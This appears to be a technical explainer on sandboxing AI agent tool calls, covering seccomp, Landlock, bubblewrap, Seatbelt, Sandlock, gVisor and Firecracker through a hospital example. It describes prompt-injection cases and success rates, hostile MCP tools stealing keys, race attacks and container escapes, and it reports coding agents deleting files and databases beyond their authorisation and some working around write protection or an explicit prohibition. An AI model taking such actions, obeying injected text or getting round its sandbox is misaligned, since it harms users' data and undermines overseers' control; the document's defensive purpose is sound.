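# Sandboxes for AI tool calls: restricted system calls, virtual machines, confidential containers and routing by policy

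## What happens when an AI agent calls a tool, and what can go wrong?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model plans, calls tools and reads the results, and repeats this until it has an answer. The tools are ordinary programs that run code, open files, query databases and contact other services, and nearly all of them need some access to the machine or the network to be useful. A sandbox is an environment that limits what such a program can read, change and contact, whatever the program tries.

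Sandboxes are older than AI agents. Browsers use them to confine the scripts in web pages, and phones use them to confine apps, usually under permissions that a developer chose for a program with a fixed purpose. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) points out that this arrangement doesn't carry over to agents, because there is no app or app developer. The agent starts from a request in plain language and in effect puts together new programs as it goes.

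Suppose a hospital rents machines from a cloud provider and runs an assistant for its staff on them. The assistant has four tools:

- (A) a date calculator, which counts the days between two dates and needs neither files nor a network;
- (B) a Python interpreter, which runs code that the model has just written;
- (C) a document converter from another company, which turns letters and scans into plain text;
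- (D) an analysis of patient records, which must stay in the EU and whose data the cloud provider must not be able to read.

### The path of a tool call

A doctor asks the assistant to summarise a PDF referral letter. The harness, the ordinary software that carries out the model's tool calls, sends the model the question and a list of tools. Many harnesses collect this list through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common protocol that agents use to find and call tools in separate programs called MCP servers. Each entry gives the tool's name, a description of what it does and a schema for its inputs (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

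The model picks the converter and writes a request. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists three fields in a request from Claude, the company's model family: an id, the tool's name and an input object, which here would hold the letter's location. The model contributes only this text, and Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own."

Next the harness parses the request, matches the name to a program and starts it. This creates a process, a running program that has the rights of a user account. The request named one letter, but the process can open every file that the account can open, and so can the date calculator if the harness starts it the same way. Sandboxes exist to restrict this excess access. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) advises developers to warn users that MCP servers on their machine run with the same privileges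 as the program that launches them. A permission manifest, a machine-readable list of the resources a tool may use, can record tighter limits, but some mechanism still has to enforce them.

When the converter finishes, the harness returns its output to the model under the same id, as text in the same context as the doctor's question. The model then either answers the doctor or calls another tool.

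So far the converter has run on the hospital's own rented machine, but it might instead be a remote service. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) describes how the harness connects to each kind of server. It launches a local server as a subprocess and exchanges messages with it over the standard input and output streams, and it reaches a remote server by sending a web request. The messages mean the same either way, so the model can use both in the same way, but the security risks are very different. A local converter can damage the hospital's machine, though the hospital can confine it. A remote converter has no access to that machine, but the letter leaves the hospital's control, and the hospital's sandbox can't limit what the other company does with it. The hospital can only control what it sends and how it treats the reply. Some tools run on the AI developer's servers instead, including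 versions of web search and code execution that Anthropic offers.

### Kernels, containers and virtual machines

The kernel is the core of the operating system. It sits between a process and the hardware, and controls files, memory, devices and the network. To open the letter, the converter has to make a request to the kernel, known as a system call. A program can hardly affect anything outside its own memory without system calls, so they are an obvious place to put a check.

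A container is a program packaged with its files and given a restricted view of the machine. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) explains that Linux restricts containers through features such as namespaces, which give a group of processes its own process list, network and file tree, and control groups, which cap resources such as memory. All the containers on a machine still make their system calls to one shared kernel. A virtual machine imitates an entire computer and boots its own kernel. The hypervisor is the software that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart. "Host" here means the machine on which a sandbox runs, including its operating system, hypervisor and administrators.

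Every guarantee rests on a trusted computing base: all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. A container's base includes the host's kernel and the software that sets the container up, and either can fail. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, recounts a flaw in runc, a program that starts containers and underlies many agent sandboxes. It leaked a reference to a directory on the host, and a specially built container could follow that reference out to the host's files. (The flaw now has a patch.)

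If only the model's training stops an agent from sending out patient records, then the model is part of the trusted computing base, even though its behavior is probabilistic. Christodorescu and colleagues compare it to a gatekeeper that refuses improper access 99% of the time, which leaves an attacker the other 1% to exploit. They prefer to treat the model as untrusted and enforce limits outside it.

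### Three dangers

The most familiar danger is that a tool, or code running inside it, harms the host. The model might write Python that deletes the wrong directory or fills the disk, or an attacker might use the interpreter to exploit a kernel flaw and take over the machine.

Tools can also harm each other without damaging the host, and a single sandbox around all four tools does not prevent this. The converter might read patient records that the analysis left in a shared folder and send them to its maker, or alter a file that the Python interpreter is about to load.

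Someone who controls the host can also spy on the tool. An administrator at the cloud provider, or an intruder with an administrator's powers, can copy the patient records out of memory while the tool analyses them. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) stresses that defences inside the software do not help here, because whoever controls the hypervisor can read the software's memory.

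That last danger is the reverse of the first. *Towards Efficiently Establishing Mutual Distrust Between Host Application and Enclave for SGX* (2020) describes both positions for Intel's SGX, a processor feature that shields part of a program, the "enclave", from the rest of the machine. The enclave's developer trusts the processor and the code inside the enclave, and treats the surrounding application, the operating system and the hypervisor as possible attackers. The surrounding application's developer treats the enclave as the possible attacker, since it may come from a third party or contain bugs. An ordinary virtual machine includes the hypervisor in its trusted computing base, so it protects the host only if the hypervisor works correctly. The patient records need a guarantee that holds even when the hypervisor is hostile.

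Sandboxes therefore can't be ranked on a single scale of security, because which one is better depends on which attacker matters. If the patient analysis runs in an ordinary virtual machine with no network connection, it can do the host very little harm, but the provider can read every record. If it runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor hides from the host, and the network is left open, the provider can't read the memory, but a malicious library inside can send the records anywhere.

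Hiding a workload from the host also does not separate the programs inside it. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "vertical" distrust, between a workload and the infrastructure below it, from "horizontal" distrust, between parties whose code shares one protected machine. A standard confidential virtual machine protects a workload from a prying host but assumes that everything inside is mutually trusted. In one of the paper's examples, several hospitals may want to pool patient data for a diagnostic model without revealing their data to one another or to the supplier of the code.

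### Prompt injection, hostile tools and plain error

A prying host can do harm even when the agent makes no mistake, but the other two dangers usually start with a failure higher up in the system. The cause that has had the most attention is prompt injection, in which the model obeys text in a document, web page or tool result as if its user had written it. The referral letter might contain an instruction, in white type on a white page, to look up another patient and send that patient's record to an outside address. The converter extracts the text, the harness returns it, and the model now has two sets of instructions in one context. Forough and colleagues cite a similar real case, EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

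How often does it work? In the contest behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. Every model gave way at least sometimes. The rates ran from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both models have since had successors. Half a percent sounds reassuring, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt were independent, 200 attempts at that rate would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, which is about 63%. (They are not really independent, since people learn from their failures and defenders may notice the attempts, so this is only a rough guide.)

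Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that prompt injection can be completely fixed. Its paper *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model has no built-in distinction between instructions and data. The NCSC therefore advises system builders to reduce the impact of an attack as well as its likelihood. This is a good argument for sandboxes, which can limit the effects of an injection without having to recognise it.

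Hostile tools can attack more directly, because their code is already running. Model Context Protocol's security guidance includes an example of a start-up command that installs a package and, on the same line, uploads the user's private login key to a stranger's website. A tool can also attack through its description, which the model reads as guidance on how to use it. *Why MCP security is different* notes that the operator of a remote server can change that description at any time, while a local package changes only when the user installs an update, which few users inspect.

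An agent can also do damage when nobody is attacking it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents harmless chores and counted the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. One chore was to tidy a folder of five files, one of which held the only copy of a set of production passwords. Three of the four agent products tested deleted the password file. On a set of paired tasks, Claude Code overstepped in none of the runs when the prompt spelled out what was allowed, and in 17.1% when the same prompt left that paragraph out. The rate also depended on the harness. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for three more permissive products. The paper also cites real losses, including the production database of a company called PocketOS, which a coding agent erased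 in 2026 together with the backup on the same volume.

Newer models still do this, though on average mildly. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, cut off 100 real coding sessions partway and had a second model play the user and the tools for the rest. Three recent models averaged between 1.4 and 1.5 on a scale where 1 is least concerning and 10 most. The situation made far more difference than the model did. The unwanted behaviour appeared in 1% to 94% of sessions, depending on the set-up. In one set-up, the agent had to edit a file that turned out to be write-protected, and some agents looked for a way round the protection. An explicit written prohibition stopped two of the models completely, but Kimi K3 kept doing it. In practice, write protection that the agent's own account can remove works only if the agent complies with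 it, as with a written instruction.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) covers smaller violations. It found that coding agents made unintended changes to the body of the code in up to 59% of cases. It also found agents removing the wrong file because they had not checked which other files depended on it. These three sets of figures measure different things, so averaging them would be a mistake.

A sandbox helps against all of these causes because it restricts what a process does, whatever led to it. Rashidi argues that a well-behaved model can still execute something dangerous if nothing constrains it, and that an attacker who has taken full control of the model gains nothing if the execution layer blocks the action. But a sandbox blocks only actions outside its limits. If the tidying agent has write access to the folder, the sandbox will let it delete the password file, just as it will let an agent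 with permission to delete a database do so.

### Sandboxing the agent or only the tool

Red Hat, a software company that is developing agent sandboxes with NVIDIA and so has a product to promote, sorted more than 20 sandboxing systems by what they enclose. Some enclose the whole agent, including the harness, its tool calls and any code the model writes. Others keep the harness outside and isolate only the generated code. An intermediate design has a platform run the planning loop and pass each piece of execution to a disposable sandbox. The platform adds passwords and keys at the network boundary so that the code never holds them.

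Sandboxing the whole agent prevents tool calls from bypassing the sandbox by an unusual route. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* compares two agent systems on this point. IronClaw runs the tools it calls directly inside WebAssembly, a portable code format whose programs get only the access that the runtime grants, but tools it reaches through an MCP server bypass that runtime. NemoClaw launches the entire agent in a sandbox, which avoids most of the problem. The harness can also have flaws. Rashidi reports that some versions of Claude Code could execute code from an untrusted project before the user had agreed to trust it (Anthropic has since fixed this). A sandbox around only the tools would not contain a failure in the harness that launches them, and a harness outside the sandbox typically holds the credentials.

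The drawback of a single sandbox is that it applies the same limits to everything inside it. In the hospital example, the third-party converter would share a sandbox with the patient records, and the limits would have to be loose enough for the most demanding of the four tools. The date calculator would then get network access because another tool needs it. Separate sandboxes give each tool its own limits and isolate the tools from one another, but they add some delay and complexity. IsolateGPT, a research system that Rashidi describes, isolates third-party components in this way and lets them interact only through defined interfaces. It added less than 30% overhead on most of the queries its developers tested. A system can also use both approaches, with an outer sandbox around the agent and narrower ones around individual tools.

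Even a perfect sandbox around the tool is not enough for the patient analysis, though, because the harness receives the result and passes it to the model. If the harness runs on an ordinary machine at the same cloud provider, the provider can read the result there, and if another company hosts the model, that company receives it too. Forough and colleagues warn that protecting one component of an agent's pipeline does not automatically protect the rest. The hospital therefore has to either keep identifiable data out of the result or extend the protection to everything that handles it.

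## How can the operating system restrict a tool that shares its kernel?

The kernel checks every system call against the rights of the user account behind it, but these checks do not separate tools that share an account. Linux and macOS therefore offer further checks that apply to one process and everything it starts, without a second kernel.

### Filtering system calls with seccomp

Linux has several hundred system calls, and a program never uses most of them. Seccomp-bpf lets a process give the kernel a filter, a small program in a restricted instruction set called BPF, which the kernel runs before each later system call. The filter receives the call's number, the calling convention and the values in the argument registers. Its return value determines whether the kernel carries out the call, refuses it with an error code, kills the process or hands the call to another program for a decision.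 Child processes inherit the filter, and if a process has installed several, the kernel applies the strictest result.

Once the date calculator has loaded, it only has to read its input, write an answer and exit, so a filter that blocks nearly all other system calls would confine it well. The Python interpreter is harder to confine because it has to open files.

Suppose the program opens `/srv/b-out/table.csv`. It stores the path as text in its own memory and calls `openat`. On a 64-bit Intel or AMD machine, the filter receives the number 257, which means `openat`, along with a code for the starting directory, flags that include whether the file is for reading or writing, and a pointer such as 0x7ffd1c20. The pointer is the memory address where the path begins, and a BPF filter can't read what is stored there. If the program then writes `/srv/patients/records.csv` at the same address and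 calls `openat` again with the other arguments unchanged, the filter receives the same values.

A seccomp filter can stop a program from opening any file for writing, but it can't allow writing in one folder and forbid it in another, because the file's path is passed through a pointer that the filter can't follow. It can't restrict connections by destination either, since `connect` also takes its address through a pointer. It can stop a program from creating an internet socket at all, because the kind of socket is a plain number in a register.

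Linux deliberately prevents seccomp filters from following pointers, so they can't read the path of a file being opened. If they could, another thread could change the path after the check and before the kernel used it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* presents the ban on pointers as protection against this race. It also states, "System call filtering isn't a sandbox", and describes seccomp as a way to expose less of the kernel, which developers should combine with other mechanisms. A filter that doesn't check the calling convention may let through the wrong call, because system call number 2 opens a file in the 64-bit convention but creates a process in the 32-bit one.

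### File and port rules with Landlock

Landlock, part of Linux since version 5.13, can restrict access to files based on their location. It runs inside the kernel and checks the file that the kernel has found, so a program cannot evade the check by changing the text of the path afterwards.

*Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes how a process can restrict itself. The process creates a ruleset that lists the kinds of action to forbid by default, such as reading files, writing files or connecting over TCP. It then adds rules that permit some of these actions, either for a directory and everything beneath it or for a network port. Finally, it applies the ruleset to itself. None of this requires administrator rights, and the process can't remove the ruleset afterwards. It can apply up to 16 layers of rulesets, and an action is allowed only if every layer permits it.

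The network rules restrict connections by port, not by address, so a tool that may connect to port 443 may do so on any server.

Landlock's coverage also depends on the age of the kernel. Landlock gained TCP rules in version 4 of its interface and UDP rules only in version 10. Before version 3 it could not forbid truncation, so a program barred from reading or writing the patient records could still have emptied the file if its user account had the right to. Salaün advises developers to check which version the kernel supports and enforce whatever is available. That is sensible for a desktop program that uses Landlock to limit the damage from its own bugs, since partial protection is better than none. It is more dangerous for a harness that relies on the sandbox to contain model-written code, because the harness would give weaker protection on an older kernel and might not report it.

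Linux mostly checks permission when a program opens a file, not at each later read or write. If the harness leaves a file open when it starts a tool, the tool can keep using it even if the new rules would stop the tool from opening it. The harness should therefore close everything the tool doesn't need.

### Namespaces and Seatbelt

Landlock refuses access to files that a program can name, but a namespace can give the program a file tree that doesn't contain those files. Many agent sandboxes build such trees with bubblewrap, a small Linux program whose command is `bwrap`. Zed, the company behind the Zed code editor, gives `bwrap --ro-bind / / -- echo hello` as the simplest useful example. This command creates a new namespace, attaches the machine's real file tree as read-only and runs `echo` inside. Without the attached file tree, the command would fail because `echo` would be missing. A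 stricter sandbox attaches only a few directories.

A network namespace works in a similar way. If it contains no link to the outside, programs inside can't send anything over the network. They can still communicate with other programs on the same machine through Unix sockets, some of which have names in the file tree. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns that access to one such socket, which controls the Docker container system, effectively grants access to the host.

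Salaün argues that namespaces can help to build sandboxes but were not designed for access control, and that their complexity can cause security problems when untrusted programs can manipulate them. Out of a similar concern, Ubuntu's default policy since version 24.04 has stopped bubblewrap from creating the namespaces it needs. Anthropic's remedy is a profile that exempts only bubblewrap, while OpenAI's *Sandbox* offers a command that turns the restriction off for the whole machine. Anthropic's is the better choice where it works, because it leaves the restriction in place for every other program.

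On macOS, the usual mechanism is Seatbelt. The program `sandbox-exec` starts a command under a profile, a text file of rules about system calls, files and the network. The rules also apply to every process that the command starts. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) explains why the coding tool Cursor chose Seatbelt. Apple's newer App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program that an agent might run, containers would have allowed only Linux programs, and virtual machines used too much memory and took too long to start. Apple deprecated `sandbox-exec` in 2016, but Chrome and other major programs still depend on Seatbelt.

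Seatbelt can check a path against a pattern when a process tries to access a file. Cursor hides certain files from its agent, and on Linux it has to find all of them before a command starts and cover each with an inaccessible copy. Haugland calls this the slowest part of the Linux sandbox and says filtering file operations as they happen would be easier, but seccomp gives no easy access to the path.

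### A policy for the Python interpreter

A reasonable policy for tool B, the Python interpreter, lets it read its libraries and write to one folder, but not open any connections. Suppose Python and its libraries are under `/usr` and the results folder is `/srv/b-out`.

The harness starts a child process and closes the files and connections the child doesn't need. The child gives up the ability to gain new privileges, which both Landlock and seccomp require of an ordinary program. It applies a Landlock ruleset, then a seccomp filter, and then replaces its own program with the Python interpreter. Both sets of limits stay in force after the replacement.

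| Line of the policy | What enforces it | How |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Read the libraries | Landlock | The ruleset covers all file actions, and one rule permits reading and executing under `/usr`. |
| Write one folder | Landlock | A second rule permits reading, creating, changing and deleting files under `/srv/b-out`. |
| Open no connection | seccomp | The filter refuses to create internet or Unix sockets. An empty network namespace, or Landlock network rules on a recent kernel, can back it up. |

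If the generated code tries to open the patient records, seccomp allows the call because the interpreter needs `openat`. Landlock has no rule for that directory, so the kernel returns "permission denied". If the code tries to fetch a web page, it fails when it tries to create a socket. Saving a chart in `/srv/b-out` works. On macOS, a single Seatbelt profile could cover all three cases.

The code can still delete everything in `/srv/b-out`. It can also use up the machine's memory or fill the disk unless the policy adds control groups and a disk quota. None of these rules hides anything from the cloud provider.

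### Sandlock's division of labour

The policy for tool B is fixed before the code starts, but some decisions depend on what a program is doing at the time. For example, a command that installs a package needs the network, but the tests that run afterwards usually don't.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes an open-source Linux sandbox built around this difference. The sandbox works without administrator rights and adds only a few milliseconds to the start of a command. The kernel enforces the rules it can decide in advance. Landlock restricts which paths a program may read or write, which TCP ports it may use and which other processes it may signal, and a seccomp filter blocks system calls that the program should never make. A supervisor, which is an ordinary program outside the sandbox, handles everything that depends on run-time values, including the address of a connection, the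 arguments one program passes when it starts another, and file changes that the user wants to review before they take effect.

When a seccomp filter returns the user notification verdict, the kernel pauses the thread that made the call and sends the supervisor the call's number and register values. The supervisor can read the program's memory to see what the pointers refer to before it responds. Sandlock holds a new process back until the supervisor is connected, so no untrusted code runs unsupervised. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can enforce a rule reliably, Sandlock denies the action. It also will not start on kernels with a Landlock version below 6, whereas Salaün's advice would be to continue with weaker rules.

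Wang and Zheng state that Landlock doesn't cover UDP, so their supervisor handles that traffic. This was true of the kernel they tested, which has the seventh version of Landlock, but is no longer true of the newest kernels.

A developer can attach their own function to the supervisor. It receives selected events and can allow or deny each one, or tighten the rules for the rest of the run. In the package example, it could withdraw network access once the test program starts. Wang and Zheng warn against using the function to ban programs by name, because hostile code can rename a program or write its own version. Zed gives several ways around a rule that bans any command beginning with `git`, such as putting the command in a variable or calling Git from a Python script. The function can detect when to tighten the rules, but Landlock, seccomp and the network rules have to provide the containment.

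Sandlock can also save file changes in a separate layer, leaving the original files untouched while the program runs. When the program ends, the user can apply the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. This could have let someone notice the deleted password file in Qu and colleagues' tests before the loss became permanent. Sandlock can't recall network requests once they have been sent.

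The supervisor also counts processes and memory, which control groups would normally do. Wang and Zheng consider this good enough for buggy code but weaker than control groups against a program written to exhaust the kernel's memory.

They tested the protection with only ten cases, including a read outside the permitted folders, a connection to an unlisted host and an attempt to use more than 64 megabytes of memory. The outcome matched the policy every time. Python, Node and two common build and test tools also ran unmodified once each had access to its temporary directories. These results are decent evidence that the rules work as written, but much weaker evidence about a determined attacker, because the tests didn't include any attempt to trick the supervisor, which is part of the trusted computing base.

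### The race between checking and using

The supervisor can follow pointers, so it is exposed to the "time of check to time of use" race that seccomp's designers avoided. Suppose a tool may contact only 192.0.2.10. One of its threads stores that address in memory and calls `connect`. The kernel pauses the thread and notifies the supervisor, which reads the address, finds it on the list and tells the kernel to continue. Before the kernel reads the address for itself, a second thread that is still running replaces it with the attacker's address, and the kernel connects there.

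Sandlock deals with it in three ways, depending on the call:

- For network calls, the supervisor never tells the kernel to continue. It copies the address once and checks the copy. Then it obtains a duplicate of the tool's socket, which refers to the same underlying connection, and connects it using the checked copy. The tool's own memory no longer matters.
- The supervisor can't start a program on the tool's behalf in this way, because the call has to replace the process that makes it. Sandlock instead freezes every thread and process that could change the memory in question, reads the arguments and lets the call proceed. If it can't freeze them all, it refuses the call.
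- Rules about which paths a program may use stay in Landlock, and Sandlock does not pass paths to the developer's function at all.

The same kind of race can occur when a person does the checking. Zed describes an attack on its own sandbox in which an agent already has permission to write in `/foo`. One part of the agent asks for write access to `/foo/bar`, which looks harmless. Another part replaces `/foo/bar` with a symbolic link, a file that redirects to another location, in this case the user's home directory. If the swap happens after the user clicks "allow" and before bubblewrap attaches the directory, the sandbox gets write access to the whole home directory, and the agent can add the attacker's key to the list of keys trusted to log in. The gap usually lasts only a few hundred microseconds, but an attacker can keep trying until one swap succeeds. Zed's sandbox detects the swap and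 refuses to run the command.

### Separate stages with separate permissions

A hijacked agent is most dangerous when one process can read private data, receive text from strangers and send messages out. Wang and Zheng point out that a sandbox around a single process can't separate these abilities, because a legitimate step often needs all three. Sandlock therefore lets a developer split a task into stages, each with its own rules, and connect them with pipes, which carry one program's output to the next program's input.

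In the paper's example, the first stage may read a directory of private data and prints a file from it. The second stage converts the text to capitals and has no access to that directory. If an attacker takes over the second stage, they get whatever came through the pipe but can't open any other private file.

The hospital could treat its document converter the same way. The converter would read one letter without a network connection and pass plain text to the next stage. A separate stage with network access, for example to look up a drug in a public database, would receive only the drug's name.

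The kernel enforces the limits on each stage, but it doesn't inspect the data in the pipe. A malicious letter could still put an instruction into the text that the model reads later, or hide a patient's details in what should be the name of a drug. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that a compromised stage can influence the data passed to later ones, and that Sandlock can't check whether the developer has divided the task sensibly. Stages limit what an injected instruction can achieve, but the hospital would still need to check the data that passes between them.

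### What coding agents use by default

Coding agents run more model-written commands than most other agents, and several now come with a sandbox made from these parts. The table gives the defaults for local use on Linux in the vendors' own documentation. On macOS all four use Seatbelt. (Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that Cursor became Grok Build on 30 November. Its documentation used the old name.)

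| Agent | On by default? | Linux mechanism | Where commands can write | Network |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code | No | bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter | Working directory and a temporary directory | Asks about each new domain |
| Codex | Yes | bubblewrap and seccomp | Workspace and temporary directories, except `.git` and some settings | Off |
| Cursor | Yes, for commands that can run in it | Landlock and seccomp, with bubblewrap as a fallback | Workspace and temporary directories, except protected settings | A built-in list of developer sites |
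| Zed | Yes | bubblewrap | Project directories, except `.git` | Off until the user agrees |

These arrangements change quickly. Codex used Landlock to restrict file access on Linux as recently as November 2025 (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*), but has since moved to bubblewrap. *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) shows how its default setting now becomes a `bwrap` command that mounts the whole file tree as read-only, then mounts the current directory again as writable.

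That command also shows how much these sandboxes leave readable. Anthropic says Claude Code can by default read the entire computer, apart from certain denied directories, and Cursor's *Run Modes* describes a similar default. If the hospital ran tool B under any of these three defaults, the code could read every patient record that its user account could. Protection against theft would then depend almost entirely on the network limits.

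Cursor's defaults look weak on this point. Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* states that sandboxed commands can read `~/.ssh`, where users keep their private login keys, unless the user chooses a stricter setting. The built-in list of permitted sites includes github.com, and Anthropic warns that allowing such a broad domain can let stolen data out. The stricter setting, added in October 2026, limits reading to the workspace, a few system paths and one harmless file in `~/.ssh`.

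The sandboxes also cover less of the agent than a user might expect. In Claude Code, the sandbox applies to shell commands. The built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. If the hospital installed its third-party document converter as a local MCP server, the sandbox would not confine it. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or the company's separate sandbox program to bring these parts under one boundary. Zed's sandbox also excludes MCP servers and the editing tool.

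Even shell commands can sometimes run outside the sandbox. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has set it to stop. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may retry it outside. The user normally has to approve the retry, but Anthropic notes that an existing rule allowing, for example, all `curl` commands also approves it without a prompt. An administrator can turn these retries off. Cursor sends such retries to a second model for review and warns that the reviewer can make mistakes. Codex asks the user by default, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes an option to let a reviewing agent decide.

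The vendors accept these exceptions partly because they want the sandbox to reduce approval prompts, which users eventually stop reading carefully. Haugland reports that sandboxed agents in Cursor stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. That figure measures convenience and is little evidence of security, though people are safer with a sandbox they leave on than with a stricter one they turn off.

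Another weakness is that a sandboxed program can leave behind code for an unsandboxed one to run. Git, the usual tool for tracking changes to code, can run scripts called hooks when a developer saves a set of changes. If an agent could write a hook, the script would run with the developer's full rights when they next triggered it. All four products guard against this, but not always completely. On macOS, Anthropic's separate sandbox program checks each write as it happens, so it also protects repositories that the agent creates during the session. On Linux, it lists forbidden paths only at launch and doesn't cover repositories created later. Protecting hooks isn't enough, because Zed notes that an agent can also put a harmful build script in the project itself, which runs when the developer next builds the program in an ordinary terminal. The hospital should therefore treat everything in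 `/srv/b-out` as untrusted data and never execute it outside a sandbox.

### Flaws in the shared kernel

All of these rules depend on the kernel that enforces them. The Python interpreter needs some system calls to do any work, and each of them runs kernel code on input that the interpreter supplies. If that code has a flaw, an attacker may be able to use it to take control of the kernel. The seccomp filter and the Landlock ruleset are data in the kernel's memory, so the attacker could then disable or bypass them and read the files of every other tool on the machine.

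Seccomp makes this less likely, since a flaw in a system call is harder to reach if the filter blocks that call. It can't help with flaws in the calls the tool needs. Landlock and namespaces can also have bugs.

Wang and Zheng exclude kernel flaws from their threat model, along with side channels, attackers who already have administrator rights and deliberate attempts to exhaust the kernel's resources. That seems reasonable for a developer's own laptop, where the most likely problem is a careless command or a malicious package that looks for passwords. It is harder to defend for a server that runs code from mutually hostile customers, for which they recommend a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel.

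## What does giving a tool its own kernel add?

If a tool's system calls go to its own kernel, an attacker who exploits a flaw in that kernel controls the sandbox but still has to find a way to the host. Developers can provide such a kernel in two main ways. gVisor, an open-source project that Google started, imitates the Linux kernel in an ordinary program. A virtual machine boots a real kernel, the guest kernel, and relies on the processor and a hypervisor to confine it.

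Agents have made the extra protection more attractive. Rashidi reports that frontier models have broken out of containers in which researchers had planted weaknesses. A Fedora Magazine guide to running coding agents in microVMs points to recent kernel flaws that let ordinary users become administrators, and suggests that containers aren't a strong enough boundary for an agent that runs unattended.

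### gVisor

The main part of gVisor is a program called the Sentry, which implements Linux system calls itself and keeps its own process list, file tree and network software. When the tool makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and the Sentry handles it, so the tool can run much as it would on Linux. Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox*, the documentation for the gVisor feature of Google's container service, describes gVisor as nearly transparent to a container and says the application inside needs no changes.

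The Sentry is a process on the host, so it still needs the host's kernel for memory, processor time and real files. Instead of passing the tool's calls through, it makes its own calls from a much shorter list, and a seccomp filter blocks any call not on that list. If the tool makes an obscure system call that Linux implements with a flaw, the Sentry either handles the call itself or returns an error, so the flawed code in the host's kernel never runs.

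The Sentry can have flaws too, but its developers wrote it in Go, a language that prevents many of the memory errors that attackers exploit in the Linux kernel, which is mostly in C. However, the Sentry imitates Linux incompletely, and some programs depend on calls or details that it lacks. Programs that make a great many system calls also run more slowly.

### Virtual machines and Firecracker

Modern processors have a mode for running virtual machines. In this mode the guest kernel can serve its programs without help from the host, but the processor translates every memory address twice. The guest kernel's own tables turn a program's address into what the guest treats as a physical address. A second set of tables, which the guest can't change, turns that into a real location in the machine's memory. If the second set has no entry for a page of memory, nothing in the virtual machine, including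 the guest kernel, can read or write that page.

The guest also needs a disk and a network connection. The host usually imitates these in software that has to process whatever the guest sends, so each imitated device is another possible source of flaws. In 2015, researchers found a flaw in the virtual floppy drive of QEMU, a widely used program for running virtual machines. The flaw exposed even hosts that had no use for a floppy drive.

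Firecracker is an open-source program that runs microVMs with only five emulated devices, according to its website. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, built it and uses it for Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand. Firecracker relies on KVM, a part of the Linux kernel that lets Linux act as a hypervisor, so the host's kernel stays in the trusted computing base even though the tool never makes a system call to it.

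### One file request by three routes

Suppose the hospital's Python interpreter asks to open `/srv/b-out/table.csv`, the file from the earlier seccomp example.

In a plain container, the `openat` call goes directly to the host's kernel. The kernel looks up the path in the container's view of the file tree, checks the permissions and returns a number that the interpreter can use to read the file. To get into the host, an attacker needs only one flaw in the kernel code that the permitted calls reach, or one mistake in the container's set-up.

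Under gVisor, the call goes to the Sentry, which looks up the path in its own file tree. If the file exists only in the sandbox's memory, the Sentry can handle the call without opening anything on the host. If the file is in a folder that the hospital has shared from the host, the Sentry has to open the real file, either through access to the folder that gVisor set up at the start or through a separate helper process called the gofer. The host's kernel then receives a request from the Sentry or the gofer, and the interpreter gets back a number that only the Sentry can match to the open file.

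An attacker would first have to exploit a flaw in the Sentry to run their own code inside it. That code would run in an unprivileged process behind a strict seccomp filter, so the attacker would need another flaw, either in the gofer or in the host kernel's handling of the few system calls the filter allows. However, the tool influences the requests that the Sentry makes, so the attacker could skip the first step if one of those requests triggered a flaw in the host kernel directly.

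In a Firecracker microVM, the guest kernel handles `openat` and looks for the file on a virtual disk, which is often one large file on the host. If the guest already has the relevant parts of the disk in memory, the request never leaves the guest. Otherwise, the guest kernel queues a request for the blocks it needs and notifies the virtual disk. KVM passes the notification to Firecracker, which reads the blocks from the large file and copies them into the guest's memory. The request that reaches the host contains block numbers but not the file's path.

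An attacker inside a microVM would usually start by taking over the guest kernel, which may not be hard. Fedora Magazine notes that the microVMs in its guide start as the administrator even if the developer has chosen another account, so its start-up script has to switch to an ordinary user. Control of the guest kernel gives the attacker everything inside the microVM. To get out, they could exploit a flaw in Firecracker's code by sending malformed requests to its virtual devices. In a well-configured system, that leaves them in an unprivileged process behind a seccomp filter and namespaces, so they would also need a flaw in the host's kernel. A suitable flaw in KVM would let them skip Firecracker, because KVM runs in the host's kernel.

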